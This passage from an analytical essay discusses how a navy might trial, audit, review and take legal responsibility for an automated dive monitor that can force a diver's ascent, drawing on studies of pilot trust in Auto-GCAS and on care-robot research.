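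For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably, could see on their display when it was about to act, and recognised its recovery manoeuvre as one they might fly themselves.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, found that the test pilots trusted the system more because they respected its engineers, and were more willing to believe a fellow pilot than a manager. Rumours reduced trust, including one that blamed the system for a crash in an aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots thought they had flown with the system when they had used a different one with a similar name.

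Too much trust can also be dangerous. Three of the 15 test pilots said the system would change how they flew, and one pilot said he was already more comfortable flying low. The display shows two arrowheads that come together as a takeover approaches, and some pilots wanted them off by default because others might use them to judge how close to the ground they could go. A diver might similarly stay down longer, relying on the monitor, which would be a serious mistake because the rescue itself can injure them.

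Several pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system would help other pilots but that they did not need it themselves. A diver may likewise think the monitor is a good idea for the team without accepting it for themselves, so a navy should ask each diver, "Do you want this to happen to you?"

Koltai and colleagues warn that people who helped develop a system may be biased in its favour, so operational pilots are a better guide. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational pilots in the first year of a field study and found that they generally trusted Auto-GCAS to an appropriate degree. Its reliable performance and the lives it had saved contributed to their trust, but they kept some scepticism and attributed faults to hardware problems. The interviews also supported the worry that a cue before takeover could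 change how pilots fly. Pilots reported that activations did not harm their reputation, which surprised the researchers. A navy should check whether this is also true among divers, who may refuse the monitor if they expect teasing after a forced ascent.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, only about 12% of whom had ever been overridden by the system they were judging. It found only a medium-sized link between thinking the system easy to use and thinking it useful. So a better display may not be enough to persuade a diver who sees no need for the monitor.

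### Trying the monitor with divers

The F-16 results may not transfer to diving, because the pilot regains control of the aircraft within seconds, whereas a forced ascent usually ends the dive. A navy should run its own trial with divers who had no part in developing the monitor.

The divers could first wear the monitor while it only records what it would have done. They could then practise with the warnings and response checks. They should experience a forced ascent only in a simulator, because a real one would endanger them just to survey their opinions. The trial should include deliberate false alarms, because divers' opinions after a false alarm are likely to predict whether they will keep using the monitor.

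The navy should ask divers for their opinions privately, then ask again some months later. It should also watch what they do. If they often switch the monitor off, or stay down longer when it is on, that is stronger evidence than a favourable questionnaire. Even good results cannot replace individual consent.

### How consent turns into habit

A diver may read the first consent screen carefully and barely look at the fiftieth. Overrides are rare, so careless answers almost never have consequences that teach the diver to take more care. Some people may also stop objecting because they see no point. The care-home residents who needed the most help reacted a little less strongly to the forced medication, and "supposed they would get used to anything".

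King's College London suggests a physical check at each new session, but people can come to do it without thinking. The project team in the diver case also wanted a process that randomly samples the recorded confirmations and passes the results to an oversight body.

The case does not say how the sampling would work. In a practical version, someone outside the chain of command would choose some recent confirmations and speak to those divers in private. They would ask each diver what the monitor will do if the diver misses a response check, and whether the diver wants that. A confirmation would fail if the diver didn't know, or wanted something other than what the record shows.

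The sample can be fairly small. If 5% of confirmations are defective, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. One defective confirmation would show that the problem exists, though the navy would need a larger sample to estimate how common it is.

Some changes require asking the diver for consent again. Someone who agreed to an ascent after three missed prompts has not agreed to one after two, so a software update that changes the threshold should cancel the old consent. A forced ascent on the same team is also a good reason to ask again, because divers will then understand much better what they agreed to.

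### What to record

After an override, a reviewer has to reconstruct what the monitor detected, what the diver wanted and what everyone could have known at the time. A log entry such as "diver incapacitated, ascent started" barely helps, because it records the monitor's conclusion but not the evidence for it.

| Record | What it helps a reviewer establish |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings from well before the alarm until after the ascent, with any signal faults | Whether the danger was real |
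| Software version, threshold and estimated probability | Whether the monitor followed its approved rule |
| The diver's instructions as loaded on the monitor | Whether the diver had allowed the ascent |
| Every prompt, answer and cancellation, with times | Whether the diver could have responded, and did |
| What the supervisor's display showed, and what the supervisor did | Whether a human had a real chance to intervene |
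| Remaining gas, equipment condition and a medical examination | What was wrong, if anything |

The unit should seal the rebreather as soon as the diver is safe, because refilling or cleaning it could destroy the best evidence.

The navy should also record cancelled ascents, alarms that led to no ascent, and emergencies in which the monitor did nothing. If it reviewed only completed ascents, it would never find the divers the monitor missed.

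These records contain medical information and show every lapse of attention on a dive. If commanders could search them when choosing people for promotion, divers would have a good reason to leave the monitor off. Only medical staff, safety investigators and the diver should therefore have access, except where the law requires wider access.

### Who must answer for an override

The tracing condition requires a human who understood the monitor and accepted responsibility for it. The navy should name that person before the first dive. The officer who approved the monitor for the unit is probably the best choice because they could have refused to use it.

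The designers are accountable for the limits they knew about, the technician for loading the right instructions, and the supervisor for decisions they had enough time to make. None of them should sit on the panel that reviews the override.

Without a named person, responsibility can become very unclear. When Laakasuo and colleagues asked the care-home residents who was responsible for the robot's action, two-thirds chose the doctor or the programmer, and many were unsure who was ultimately to blame. In the online experiment, participants assigned the robot some moral responsibility, though less than the human nurse (3.30 against 4.44 out of 7). A robot cannot pay compensation or apologise in a way that would matter to the diver, so nobody discharges the responsibility that people assign to it.

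The named officer should also meet the diver soon afterwards to explain what happened and why. Many of the residents feared the robot partly because a patient could not ask it for reasons. This meeting only partly addresses that concern, but it gives the diver a human to question.

### Telling a false override from a justified one

Whether an override was false is only one of the things a review panel needs to find out:

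- Was the diver in danger and unable to decide?
- Did the evidence at the time meet the agreed threshold?
- Did the diver's instructions allow the ascent?

A single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" would hide the difference between an override that was false and one that went against the diver's instructions. A capable diver with both hands full may miss a response check, and the monitor may then start an ascent exactly as agreed. That override was false even though nobody broke a rule, and if it happens often, the rule needs changing. The monitor may also rescue a diver who really was incapacitated but had refused all automatic ascents. That override went against the diver's instructions, although it was not false.

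The hardest thing to establish is whether the diver was able to decide at the time, because they may have recovered before anyone examines them. The card-naming experiment and the Autoland flight showed that neither the diver's memory nor the monitor's output is reliable evidence. The amount of gas left, readings from a second sensor, recorded speech and a teammate's account are more useful. If these don't settle the question, the panel should record the case as undetermined and not count it as a life saved.

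Reviewers may also let the outcome affect their judgement. In the experiment that varied the patient's survival, nothing in the story connected the death with the nurse's decision. When the patient died, participants still rated a robot that had used force 0.60 points lower and a human 0.46 points lower, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant. A panel might similarly condemn a reasonable ascent because the diver was hurt, or excuse a reckless one because the diver was fine. To reduce this bias, the panel could decide whether the evidence met the threshold before learning the outcome, using only the records up to the start of the ascent.

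### Later thanks and complaints

A rescued diver's later gratitude should not be treated as consent, and it cannot show that the diver lacked capacity at the time. A capable person may make a bad choice, be glad that someone stopped them, and still have had the right to make it. Georgette Malette won her case even though she recovered well.

A complaint does not show that the override was wrong, either. A diver who does not remember being confused may believe they were fine. They may also be angry about something other than the decision to intervene, such as a rough ascent or a commander who read their medical data.

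A diver's thanks are more useful as evidence of what the diver values. They count most when the diver had left no instructions, because they suggest what the diver would have chosen, and count little when the diver is speaking to a superior who wants the monitor to succeed. An independent interviewer should talk to the diver soon after the rescue and again some weeks later, asking separately whether they were able to decide at the time, how the rescue was carried out, and what they want next time. If what they want next time differs from their recorded instructions, the unit should change the record before the next dive, whatever the panel concludes.

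### When to withdraw the function

Before the navy starts using automatic ascents, it should decide what would make it suspend them. After a popular rescue or a death, people will find it harder to apply a standard fairly.

Some failures justify suspension after a single case because they suggest a fault that could affect the next diver. Examples are an ascent that a properly recorded refusal should have blocked, an ascent on gas that the diver could not safely breathe at the surface, and an ascent with missing records.

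False overrides are harder to judge because the divers may have agreed to some. Suppose they accepted the monitor on the understanding that one forced ascent in six would bring up someone who needed it. If that rate is accurate, the chance that the first *n* ascents are all false is (5/6)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after 17 ascents. At the invented rate used earlier, one death for every 50 forced ascents of capable divers, there is a 29% chance that those 17 ascents would kill someone. If the monitor is supposed to be right at least half the time, five false ascents in a row would be enough to doubt that it meets this standard, since the chance of such a run would be at most about 3%.

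A navy that waits for statistical proof from automatic ascents may wait too long. Alarms and missed response checks are much more common, so they can reveal a problem earlier. If capable divers in cold water miss 30% of their checks when the designers assumed 5%, the navy can suspend automatic ascents in cold water before the monitor has forced anyone up.

Some divers may die without automatic ascents, so during a suspension the navy should keep the warnings and calls for help running, and limit it to the affected equipment or type of dive where possible. Before restoring automatic ascents, the navy should test the repair on the recorded cases that went wrong, get approval from someone outside the project, and ask the divers for consent again.

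### Legal liability for acting and for failing to act

A navy could face a claim in either case. English law is uncertain here because the main rules about capacity come from medicine.

If a supervisor knowingly forces a diver who has capacity to the surface against their will, the diver could claim trespass to the person, as Ms B did against her hospital. The diver would not have to show an injury. If the diver lacks capacity, the Mental Capacity Act protects people who provide care, as long as they took reasonable steps to establish whether the diver had capacity, and reasonably believed that the diver lacked it and that they were acting in the diver's best interests. The Act does not protect them from liability for negligence.

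These rules are hard to apply to a monitor. A monitor has no beliefs, so a court would presumably ask what the people who approved its threshold believed. They approved it months earlier and never assessed this diver on this dive. A threshold below 50% would be especially hard to defend unless the diver had agreed to it beforehand.

A navy could also be liable for failing to rescue a diver. English law generally does not require anyone to rescue a stranger, but an employer must take reasonable care of its workers. A navy that tells divers the monitor will bring them up also gives them a reason to rely on it. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed claims about soldiers' equipment and training to proceed, although courts are much more reluctant to judge decisions made in combat. A diver's family would therefore probably have a stronger case over a badly tested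 sensor than over a supervisor's choice during a covert operation.

The Mental Capacity Act protects people who withhold treatment if they reasonably believe that a valid refusal applies, and people who give treatment unless they are satisfied that one does. Even if the Act does not cover an automatic ascent, a court might reason in a similar way. A diver's clear, recorded refusal would then protect a navy that left the diver down, and would make it harder to excuse a navy that ignored the refusal.

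The manufacturer may also be liable, because British law can hold a producer responsible for injuries from a defective product without proof of negligence. The product's warnings and instructions help determine whether it was defective, so a manufacturer that conceals how often its monitor is wrong takes a considerable legal risk. The diver's signed agreement to an ascent would not remove that risk, because it does not cover a faulty monitor.

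Like the chatbot companies, a navy is more likely to face a claim over a death than over a needless intervention, so it has a reason to set the threshold too low. It could offset this by publishing the number of false overrides and compensating any diver injured by a forced ascent, without requiring proof of fault.
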